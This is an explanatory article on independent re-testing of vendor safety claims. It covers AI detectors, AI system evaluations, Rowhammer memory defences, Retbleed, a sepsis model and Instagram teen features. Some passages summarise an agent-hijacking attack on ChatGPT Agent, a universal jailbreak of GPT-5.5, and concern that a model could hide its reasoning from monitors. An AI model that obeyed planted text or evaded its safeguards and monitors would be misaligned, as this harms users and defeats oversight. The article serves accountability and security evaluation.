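# Independent re-measurement of security and safety claims about deployed systems

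## What it means to re-measure a safety or security claim

Independent re-measurement means checking a maker's safety or security claim through a new experiment, run by someone who doesn't work for the maker, on the product customers actually get. Hardware researchers have done this for more than a decade, most famously with memory chips whose makers had announced protection against Rowhammer, a way of corrupting stored data by repeatedly reading nearby data. Government institutes, nonprofits and academics now do it with AI systems, because AI vendors make similar claims: that a product resists attack, refuses harmful requests or detects what it should.

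In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado over its claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC's August 2025 complaint, traces all the numbers to tests published by the students in Norway who built the model inside Workado's tool. They made the model, which was free to use, for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado's 98.3% was their result for academic text. On a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. The 53.2% is the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model caught. If both of those figures come from the same evenly split test set,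 which the FTC did not specify, the model correctly passed about 96% of the human texts, where a coin toss would pass about half. Such a tool would be more useful to a student afraid of a false accusation than to an editor looking for machine-written text.

Nobody ran a new test in the Workado case. Workado had never tested its AI detector on the marketing copy its customers submitted, and the FTC cited no experiment of its own. A re-measurement would have meant pasting a few hundred texts of known origin into Workado's website and counting the false positives and false negatives. The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the final order 3-0. The order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The agency explained in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) that this evidence must be sufficient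 in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, as CyberScoop noted in *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A vendor's statement that a deployed system has a security or safety property | "Our detector labels 98% of texts correctly" |
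| Countermeasure (in AI also safeguard) | Any mechanism that should prevent a known harm | A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas |
| Threat model | The stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can access and can spend | A thief with laboratory equipment who holds the victim's login token for ten minutes |
| Adaptive attack | An attack that someone designs against the particular countermeasure under test, as opposed to a fixed list of old attacks | Testers learn that a filter reads only typed messages, so they put the request in an attached file |
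| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed | 50 of 1,000 attempts obtain a forbidden answer: 5% per attempt |
| False refusal rate | The share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks | A chatbot declines 4 of 100 ordinary questions about a historical massacre: 4% |

Attack success rate needs the most care. Suppose testers try each of ten forbidden goals a hundred times, and fifty of the thousand attempts work. The rate per attempt is 5%, and a vendor could truthfully publish that figure however the successes are spread across the goals. The rate per goal, meaning the share of goals achieved at least once, depends on that spread. If all fifty successes fall on one goal, it is 10%. If five fall on each goal, it is 100%, and an attacker who keeps retrying can achieve all ten.

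The false refusal rate should be reported alongside the attack success rate, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, describes the developer's aim as maximizing expected helpfulness while keeping expected safety at or above some threshold. Raising the threshold is easy, but according to the textbook, the typical drawback is a model that will not discuss historical violence even in a lesson.

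In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that neither the companies nor their evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. Readers often have to guess which attacker a number refers to.

### Four kinds of evidence

To check a claim, a buyer can read the vendor's documents, look for a certificate, read an outsider's review of the vendor's evidence, or find someone who has run a new experiment on the product.

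Vendors know their products best and can report tests that no outsider could have run, but what they test can differ from the product people use. In AI, developers usually report these tests in a system card, which they publish with a new model. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that its results come from an "offline setting" except where noted. It also generally uses results for GPT-5.5 to stand in for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with extra parallel computation at answer time. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the difference could matter. This is a sensible way to limit testing, and OpenAI discloses it, but an outsider would want to check that judgement. Other documents disclose less. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details of method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside raters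 gave xAI 25% for how precisely it defined its deployment safeguards. xAI had named safety training, system prompts and filters but said little more about them.

Certification brings in an outside laboratory and a published standard. The best known scheme for security hardware is Common Criteria, and its highest levels are demanding. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's secure elements, the small chips that guard secret keys inside YubiKey login tokens and many other devices. One arithmetic step in Infineon's cryptographic library, a modular inversion, took time that varied with its secret inputs. By recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, Roche could extract the secret key and clone the token. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. *Adventures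 in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack.

EUCLEAK exposes a second weakness of certificates, which is that each covers only a specific version. When Roche published, Infineon already had a patch, but to his knowledge it had not yet passed certification, so the certified version of the library was still the vulnerable one. heise online's *EUCLEAK* later reported that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had the flaw and needed recertifying with new software.

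In a review of evidence, the vendor presents its case and an outsider checks it for weaknesses. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this with Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might take autonomous actions that lead to catastrophe. METR read unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence from Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was low but objected that Anthropic had been imprecise in claiming that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted the conclusion, "very low but not negligible", but judged several subclaims weak "without more analysis and experimentation". It had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. METR admitted that its confidence rested partly on evidence outside Anthropic's argument, because the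 model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Reviewers of this kind are good at finding gaps in reasoning, but they have a much harder time finding out what the vendor never looked for. The vendor also usually controls what they may see and publish. METR openly acknowledged these limits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came from a pilot in which any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

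A new experiment can reveal things that no document contains. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws and at first thought them useless because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that the AI reads and obeys. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. These figures come from OpenAI; NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, confirms only in general terms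 that the work led to security improvements.

Experiments are also limited, because they cover only what the testers tried on the version they had. If the testers fail to break in, someone with more time may still succeed. The system can also change after the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5 in six hours, a single method that defeated its safeguards on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying the final ones. Vendors can also make such changes without telling anyone.

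### The layers of a deployed AI system

A deployed system includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

A user sends a request to such a system through a chat window or a programming interface (API) that other software calls. An input classifier, typically a smaller model that looks for harmful requests, may block it. A router picks which of several models should answer. That model reads the request together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company running the product. Its answer depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which also encode any tendency to refuse requests that the developer trained into it. The model may call tools to search the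 web, run code or send mail. An output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The vendor may also monitor for suspicious accounts and ban them. Products differ in the order of these steps, and many lack some of them.

Testing one layer of a deployed system can mislead about the whole. Developers usually test the base model, but a company that sells AI companions wraps the model in a system prompt that gives it a character. *Beyond Her* (2026), a paper on such products, points out that developers' published evaluations rarely examine how safety varies between personas. A router can be accurate on average and still misroute high-severity requests to the cheap model, and *RADE* (2026) gives this failure as a reason for testing end to end. Text filters do not directly control what happens when a model deletes a file or runs a shell command. *AgentWall* (2026) is a tool built to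 intercept such actions.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measures a model's own refusals separately from the effect of a filter called Jev. The experimenters recorded how the model alone handled 970 prompts, then worked out what would have happened if Jev had screened the prompts, or had also reviewed some of the answers. The model alone refused 196 prompts and answered 774. Jev had scored 481 of the answered prompts at 0.90 or more for harmfulness, and the simple filter blocks at 0.50, so it would have stopped most of the prompts the model answered. The experimenters therefore also had to examine over-refusal, because a high score is only Jev's estimate of a prompt's harmfulness. Jev reviewed answers without seeing the questions, so output review is a different test from input filtering even though the same filter does both.

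Nor can a reader calculate the whole from the parts. Suppose that an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same trick blinds both filters, 10% do. The developers of *SAFESHIELD* (2026) were careful on this point. They reported that a bare Qwen model blocked 69.0% of harmful prompts, the guardrail product NeMo Guardrails 52.0%, and their own system 88.0%, and they warned that the last figure belongs to the input and output checks together. (It is also a measurement by developers of their own product.)

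Brundage and colleagues describe the general problem as safe components in an unsafe assembly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help to cause harm once a company embeds it in software that chains many tool calls together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. UK AISI found an example of the first situation in its 2025 work with OpenAI, where some configurations let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, so the classifiers were never run on it, however good they were.

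### Why outsiders find what vendors miss

Part of the reason is money. A company that decides whether its product is safe enough to release also pays for any delay, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also point to groupthink, the habit in close teams of keeping doubts quiet and explaining warnings away, and neither problem requires bad faith.

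Designers can also miss flaws because they tend to test a protection against the attacks they had in mind while building it. CAISI's testers, much like the designers, first thought the product's other defences made the two flaws harmless. They learned otherwise because their team included people who knew conventional hacking and people who knew how to hijack AI agents. Roche found an open, programmable card with a similar Infineon chip, used it to work out how Infineon's library behaved, and then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey.

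Vendors can fairly reply that outsiders may be testing against an attacker who does not exist. OpenAI notes that UK AISI could read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, knew details of the safeguards' design and worked with account bans switched off, none of which applies to real attackers. By the end of the collaboration, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so UK AISI thinks monitoring would probably have caught anyone who tried. Roche similarly cautions that EUCLEAK requires physical access, expensive equipment and skill, and that using an affected token is still safer than using none. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI says the practice networks in its cyber capability tests do not yet include active defenders.

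Outside evaluators can also have too little access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators of AI systems get the same access as ordinary users. More documents do not necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they need access to people. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) identifies two further constraints, the pace of releases and the cost of computing.

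Whether a vendor can dismiss a result because the testers had privileged access depends on what the vendor claimed. If the claim was that nobody can get around a filter, one bypass refutes it, whatever help the testers had. If the claim was that ordinary criminals will fail, the testers have to show what someone can do with an ordinary account and the bans switched on. Results obtained with privileged access still deserve some weight, because the access partly makes up for testers having only weeks, while attackers have as long as the product stays on sale.

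## Hardware protections that failed when outsiders tested them again

Since 2014, researchers have tested three generations of memory chips for Rowhammer. In the second and third, they attacked protections that the makers had added because of earlier findings.

### How reading one row damages its neighbours

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows and leak charge, so the memory controller, usually part of the processor, refreshes every row, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read any data, the controller has to activate the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the adjacent rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, some cells in the adjacent rows lose their charge early and their bits flip.

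Processors normally stop one program from writing to another program's memory. A Rowhammer attacker gets around this by repeatedly reading their own memory until bits flip in another program's memory. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, attackers can use these flips to access data they should not see, gain higher privileges or crash the machine.

Kim and colleagues published the first large study of RowHammer in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and found errors in 110 of them (85%), according to their later summary, *RowHammer* (2016). No dedicated protection existed yet, so this figure is a baseline. Computer makers first responded by doubling the refresh rate, which halved the time an attacker had between refreshes but did not stop the attacks.

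For DDR4, the next generation of memory, chip makers used Target Row Refresh (TRR). The chip looks for rows that a program activates suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. Counting activations exactly would require a counter for every row, which is expensive, so TRR tracks only a few rows and estimates which ones are activated too often.

### Forty-two modules that passed

The makers advertised the new memory as Rowhammer-free. They also recorded this claim on the modules by setting the data field for the number of activations a row can withstand to "unlimited".

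Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, read this field on 42 recent DDR4 modules and found it set to "unlimited" on most of them. They then ran all the standard attacks, including the exact test programs from earlier studies, and no bits flipped on any module. If they had stopped there, their paper would have been independent support for the makers' claim.

Instead, the researchers tried to find out how TRR worked. The designs were secret, and an ordinary processor gives a tester little control over the commands sent to memory, so they used a programmable chip as the memory controller. TRR works during refreshes, so they could disable it by withholding refresh commands. Without TRR, bits flipped after as few as 45,000 activations, compared with about 139,000 for the previous generation of memory. The newer cells were weaker and depended entirely on TRR for protection against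 the old attacks.

The researchers then restored the refreshes one at a time. On one module, hammering two rows without any refresh flipped 2,866 bits. One refresh cut that to a single flip, and two cut it to zero, so TRR clearly worked against two-row hammering. When the researchers hammered more rows, bits flipped despite the refreshes. The chip could track four rows but not five. A module from another maker seemed to track six.

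The weaker cells made this possible. At about 45 nanoseconds per activation, an attacker can make roughly 1.4 million activations in 64 milliseconds. If it takes 50,000 activations per row, that is enough for 28 rows, far more than these trackers could follow. At 139,000 per row, it would have been enough for ten.

Frigo and colleagues then wrote a program that tried many-row patterns at random on ordinary computers, using no information about the particular chip. It flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three major makers, and on 5 of 13 mobile phones. The project page of VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind much of the work, gives 12 modules in its text but lists 13 in the table below.

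### From a third of the modules to all of them

That left 29 modules without a flip. VUSec warned that this did not make them safe, because finding the right pattern might only be a matter of time. Even so, *BLACKSMITH* described roughly 70% of TRR designs as secure against the attacks known when that research began.

Every attack published before Blacksmith hammered all its rows at the same steady rate, which maximises the disturbance but makes the rows easy for TRR to detect. Newer memory cells need fewer activations to flip, so an attack can work even if it hammers rows irregularly. The Blacksmith program varies how often, when and how intensively it activates each row, and searches for combinations that TRR misses.

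The Blacksmith Rowhammer attack flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules the team had bought, compared with 31% of a different set of modules in the 2020 study. Most of the increase probably came from the better attack rather than weaker modules, because the 2020 patterns flipped bits on 35% of the same 40 modules when the team ran them for six hours in a preliminary experiment.

Blacksmith also flipped bits on 16 of 19 low-power memory devices, the type used in phones. The team worked out how the protection operated on one of the three devices where no bits flipped, and showed that a different configuration of the program could get past it. They reported their findings through Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre before publishing them in November 2021. The three memory makers confirmed receipt, as did Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, but none told the team how it planned to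 fix the problem.

### DDR5 and the protection nobody switched on

The DDR5 standard, published in 2020, added an optional protection called Refresh Management (RFM). It works only if the memory controller counts activations and, when there have been too many, sends a command that gives the chip extra time to protect endangered rows.

Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues (2025), in *McSee*, checked whether processors send refresh management (RFM) commands to DDR5 memory. They inserted a circuit board between processor and memory and recorded the traffic with an oscilloscope while hammering the memory. They tested three processors from the first Intel and AMD families to support DDR5. None sent any RFM commands, even to a module whose data field marked RFM as required. Most of the DDR5 modules they examined listed RFM settings, so anyone reading the specifications could easily have thought it was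 in use.

The team also found that Intel's Raptor Lake processor has its own protection, separate from the memory modules, which refreshes a hammered row's neighbours at random, about once in every 1,100 activations. They calculated that a simple attack would have an even chance of success within an hour if the memory flips at 13,200 activations, and within a week if it flips at 18,800. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports recent measurements of between 5,000 and 12,000 activations for DDR5. If both sources count activations in the same way, Intel's protection alone would probably hold for less than an hour, although the attacker would also have to get past the memory's own TRR.

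*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026; first made public in 2025) reverse engineered the DDR5 versions of Target Row Refresh (TRR), a memory defense against Rowhammer bit flips. It found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, an attack had to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, which existing methods could not do. *Phoenix*'s method detects missed refreshes and resynchronizes. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and, on a production computer with default settings, gave the researchers full administrator control in as little as 109 seconds.

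All 15 modules came from SK Hynix. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers did not test other makers' modules because reverse engineering took so much effort, and that they advise against assuming those modules are safe. Google, which took part in the work, said that the takeover used a desktop machine with a recent AMD processor and that the company was still investigating whether the findings applied to other hardware.

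Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix in the researchers' tests but reduced performance by 8.4%. This is useful to owners of the affected memory, but like the 2020 result before the new patterns, it shows only that one attack fails. Attackers had already gotten past a doubled refresh rate on older memory.

Graphics memory is now a target too: *GPUBreach* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks that gain higher privileges on graphics processors.

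### What secrecy cost the testers

In early 2020, no known Rowhammer attack worked on DDR4 memory. The memory passed as "Rowhammer-free" because almost nobody outside the makers could check whether it would also resist new attacks. The known attacks hammered at most two rows at a time, which even a tracker with room for only four rows can follow. Someone who knew about that limit would quickly have tried five. But the makers did not disclose it, and Frigo and colleagues note that even the industry's largest memory buyers had to trust the makers' claims. Such claims can be wrong without the kind of cheating carmakers did in the diesel emissions case. Defences for machine-learning models have failed in much the same way.

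VUSec describes the 2020 study as two years of work. Much of the effort went into recovering facts that each maker could have disclosed in a page, and the results did not apply well to other chips because TRR differs between makers and generations. Google paid for part of the next round of research, working with the engineering firm Antmicro on two open-source test platforms for DDR5. Few groups have the equipment or patience for this work.

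Secrecy also hinders companies that want to build their own protections. Cojocar and Leong of Intel explain in *Rowhammer* (2026) that a controller can refresh a row's neighbours only if it knows which rows they are. Memory makers scramble the row numbering inside the chip and replace defective rows with spares, so the controller may protect the wrong rows. Intel studies these layouts itself and asks memory vendors for more accurate information.

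Cojocar and Leong reject the conclusion that TRR and on-chip error correction failed. They argue instead that protections wholly inside the memory are hard to validate from outside and should count as one layer among several. This is reasonable engineering advice, and TRR did make attacks more difficult. But the makers advertised memory without Rowhammer, and that claim proved false. Intel makes the processors, so it also has an interest in how blame is divided. Its post presents RFM as a shared responsibility of the memory and the controller, and two of the three processors that never sent RFM commands were Intel's.

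Intel reports two changes that would help outsiders. It has worked to reproduce published attacks, including Phoenix, after researchers disclosed them. It also says that independent laboratories now assess memory devices for Rowhammer resistance, which historically was not a standard part of checking memory for its platforms.

Microsoft published the design of Sigries, a protection in the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 server chip, so Taneja and Qureshi could look for weaknesses by analysis instead of reverse engineering. Sigries normally counts activations of a few dozen rows in each part of the memory. When too many rows are active to count, it switches to refreshing neighbouring rows at random, and later it switches back. Each mode is safe if rows enter it with no accumulated activations. Microsoft's engineers had realised that a row could carry activations into the random mode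 and had limited the resulting risk, but they considered the switch back always safe. Taneja and Qureshi argue that a row can return to the counting mode with hundreds of accumulated activations. They calculate that an attacker could cause a failure in about one second by attacking many parts of the memory in turn, compared with an average of 13 years if Sigries used random refreshing alone.

Taneja and Qureshi calculated their result and did not attack a Microsoft server. They inferred the chip's settings, which Microsoft did not publish, and assumed memory whose bits flip at 3,000 activations, which is weaker than the memory in the recent measurements they cite. They also propose a rival design. Microsoft could settle much of the question by releasing the settings or by letting someone try a Rowhammer attack on the server.

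### The case for counting every row

Google and the Phoenix researchers both want memory chips to count row activations exactly instead of estimating them. In April 2024 JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, added Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) to the DDR5 specification, with Google among the contributors. PRAC gives every row a counter. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which interrupts normal traffic so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. Attackers cannot overwhelm the tracker because it covers every row, and they cannot evade an exact count by using irregular timing.

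*PVAC* (2026) explains that counting slows memory because the chip must read, update and rewrite a counter each time a row closes, which delays opening the next one. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking, coincidentally the same figure as for the tripled refresh rate. Alerts cause longer delays. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), one alert can trigger up to four commands, each of which halts a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds.

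An attacker may be able to exploit those pauses. *JENGA* (2026) uses PRAC as an example of how counter-based protections can disrupt systems that must respond by a fixed deadline. Refreshing an endangered row also raises that row's counter, which can trigger further refreshes. The machine may miss its deadline even if the data stays intact, so a buyer who needs both would have to test response times as well as data integrity.

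There are good reasons to expect PRAC to do better than TRR. Its basic rules are public, and Cojocar and Leong mention an optional test mode for checking that its counters work, which outsiders never had for TRR. *Loaded Dice* cites two published designs for PRAC that protect memory even if cells flip after fewer than 100 activations. But these are researchers' designs, and a maker could implement the standard less well. When Google published its account, DDR5 systems did not support PRAC, so outsiders had no product to re-measure. PRAC is also optional in DDR5, as RFM was, so someone will still have to check that it is on in each machine.

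### A processor patch with the same fate

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the predictions processors make to save time. A processor predicts where a program will jump next and starts running the code there. An attacker who can influence the prediction can make the processor briefly run code that leaks secrets. Google's engineers devised a software patch called Retpoline, which replaces the most exposed kind of jump with a return instruction. Processors normally predict returns in a different way, which seemed much harder to manipulate.

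In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich published *Retbleed*, which showed that several generations of AMD and Intel processors could, under certain conditions, predict returns in the same way as the jumps that Retpoline had replaced with them. An attacker could therefore manipulate the returns as well. Wikner and Razavi found that the Linux patches slowed affected machines by 14% to 39%.

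Google had published how Retpoline worked, and in 2018 engineers openly discussed whether returns might be vulnerable on some Intel processors. Most judged an attack impractical, but four years later Wikner and Razavi demonstrated one, called Retbleed. Publication let outsiders examine the assumption that an attack was impractical, but somebody still had to spend months testing it. As with TRR, the designers had defended against the attacks they knew about. Retbleed defeated Retpoline on only some processors.

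### The countermeasures that nobody wrote about

Selection bias means these cases can't show that hardware protections nearly always fail. Researchers choose targets they suspect are weak, and a team that spends a year failing to break something will usually find it hard to publish, so there is little record of the countermeasures that hold up.

The cases are also not independent of each other. Razavi is an author of the TRRespass, Blacksmith, McSee, Phoenix and Retbleed papers. These five successes by overlapping teams reflect his skill at picking targets more than the weakness of the average countermeasure, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often protections fail across the industry.

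The figures within each study are more trustworthy, because the teams did not leave out modules that withstood the attacks. Frigo and colleagues reported that they flipped bits in 13 modules and failed to in 29, and Blacksmith reported bit flips in all 40 modules tested. The modules were not a random sample of those in use worldwide.

Some findings have been reassuring. Jattke and colleagues used McSee to re-measure Rowpress, an attack that holds memory rows open for longer so that fewer activations are needed. The original study had reported that its most effective pattern reduced the activations needed by a factor of up to 17.6, but on an ordinary computer with the same memory module, the reduction was only about twofold. In *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke (2025) reports that the cells in two DDR5 devices were about as vulnerable as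 DDR4 cells, although they had been forecast to be more vulnerable. Both results appeared in larger works that also reported successful attacks, which is probably how many reassuring measurements get published.

Published cases can also undercount failures, because makers have no reason to announce flaws they find and fix themselves, and criminals and intelligence services keep some attacks secret. Nobody knows how many unpublished cases there are.

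To estimate a failure rate, testers would have to choose countermeasures before knowing anything about their weaknesses, put similar effort into testing each one, and publish every result. The laboratories that now work with Intel could come close to this for memory if they publish failures as well as passes and list the attacks they used. Buyers would need that list because they could learn very little about a module on sale today from a pass against the attacks of 2020.

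## Turning a vendor's claim into a test it can fail

In 2026 researchers reported that 10 of the 22 child-safety features they had tested on YouTube failed. YouTube replied that it had spent over a decade building "industry-leading parental controls", and that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Both statements could be true even if the features don't work. "Industry-leading" doesn't specify a competitor or a measurement, and the 84% figure measures parents' confidence, which a filter could raise without working.

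Before testing a statement like this, someone has to turn it into a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

### Rewriting "industry-leading protection"

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot with "industry-leading protection" for teenagers. The product and all the numbers here are invented. A tester would first fill in seven items.

| Item | What the tester writes down |
|---|---|
| Source and date | The company's product page, with a copy saved on 1 October 2026 |
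| Property | The chatbot does not give teenagers instructions for self-harm |
| Population of uses | English chats in the phone app, from new accounts registered to 14-year-olds, on default settings |
| Threat model | A teenager without technical skills who spends up to ten minutes rewording each request |
| Metric | Attack success rate per goal: the share of 300 listed requests for which testers get usable instructions at least once |
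| Threshold | 2% |
| Refuting result | A measured rate too far above 2% for chance to explain |

The claim now reads: "As of 1 October 2026, a 14-year-old with a new account and ten minutes can get self-harm instructions from the app on at most 2% of requests for them." This is much narrower than the slogan, but it can be false. The tester should also decide beforehand how to treat a result close to 2%, which may neither refute nor support the claim.

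The rewritten claim still doesn't compare the chatbot with the rest of the industry. To test this, the tester would name the rival chatbots in advance and give each the same 300 requests in the same week. The claim fails if any rival does clearly better. The tester should also set a limit on the false refusal rate, say 5% of ordinary questions about health and mood, so that no chatbot can score well by refusing everything.

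The company never promised 2%, so the tester should show it the rewritten claim before the experiment and ask what figure it would accept. Asking early also means the company must raise any objections to the wording before it knows the result. If the company won't name a figure, the tester has to choose a threshold and give reasons for it. A bad result then means the product missed the tester's standard, which is a weaker finding than a broken promise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define metrics and criteria themselves, while companies get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. The AI evaluator Apollo Research also organises assessments around claims.

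### A sepsis alarm that scored 0.63

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic and the University of Colorado's health system jointly reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83.

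The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Their counts imply that about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

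In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. His team combined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's public surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Epic and his team also disagreed about when sepsis begins. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during the stay but not when, so a score that rises after doctors have started treatment can be counted as a correct prediction. Epic's model made this problem worse by using antibiotics as an input, since doctors give them when they already suspect an infection.

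The patients matter at least as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a search for the reasons in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model tends to do worse where patients are more complex and sepsis is more common. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the first version at four health systems with one definition of sepsis and got AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The choice of health system alone moved the score by almost as much as the gap between Michigan's 0.63 and the top of Epic's range.

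Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study, objecting that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before use and had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. The threshold was within Epic's own recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more patients with sepsis. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic's better point concerned 183 patients whom the model flagged and whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. The alerts might have helped these patients, but to find them staff would have had to respond to alerts on 6,971 patients, about 38 for each of the 183.

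Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals tune it on their own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model's training used Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, as the outcome. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. For this claim, Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees on 25 February 2025.

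They tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters, also using Sepsis-3, and measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems. Epic's claim held up, and at two of the systems the model beat it. But the result comes with conditions that belong in the wording of the claim:

- Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases.
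- All four systems had tuned the model first, so the result does not cover the model untuned.
- The model was already in use. Its alerts may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 takes as signs of a suspected infection, which would flatter the model. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small.

A hospital might also care about how many of the flagged patients have sepsis. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had the condition. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, which supports what Epic had said about local thresholds. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and the better figures do not apply to it.

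### Forty-seven safety tools for teenagers

Sometimes a vendor claims only that a feature exists and does a certain thing. Meta has made dozens of such claims about protecting teenagers on Instagram. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower who had led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015, tested these features with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), published by the children's charity Fairplay and other campaign groups, presents the results.

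Meta's website listed 53 safety announcements. The testers dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test without uploading harmful content, leaving 47. Some of the listed features no longer existed, which is a good reason to save a dated copy of every claim. The testers then created Instagram accounts for teenagers on default settings, for supervising parents, and for adults and teenagers with bad intentions. For each feature, they wrote a scenario that specified when the feature should activate and what it should do. They recorded their screens and graded each feature by fixed rules.

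| Rating | Rule | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The feature is gone, or people can get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort | 30 |
| Yellow | It works as described, but it only reduces harm, does not make the wider community safer, or is off by default | 9 |
| Green | It works, prevents harm, benefits the wider community and is on by default | 8 |

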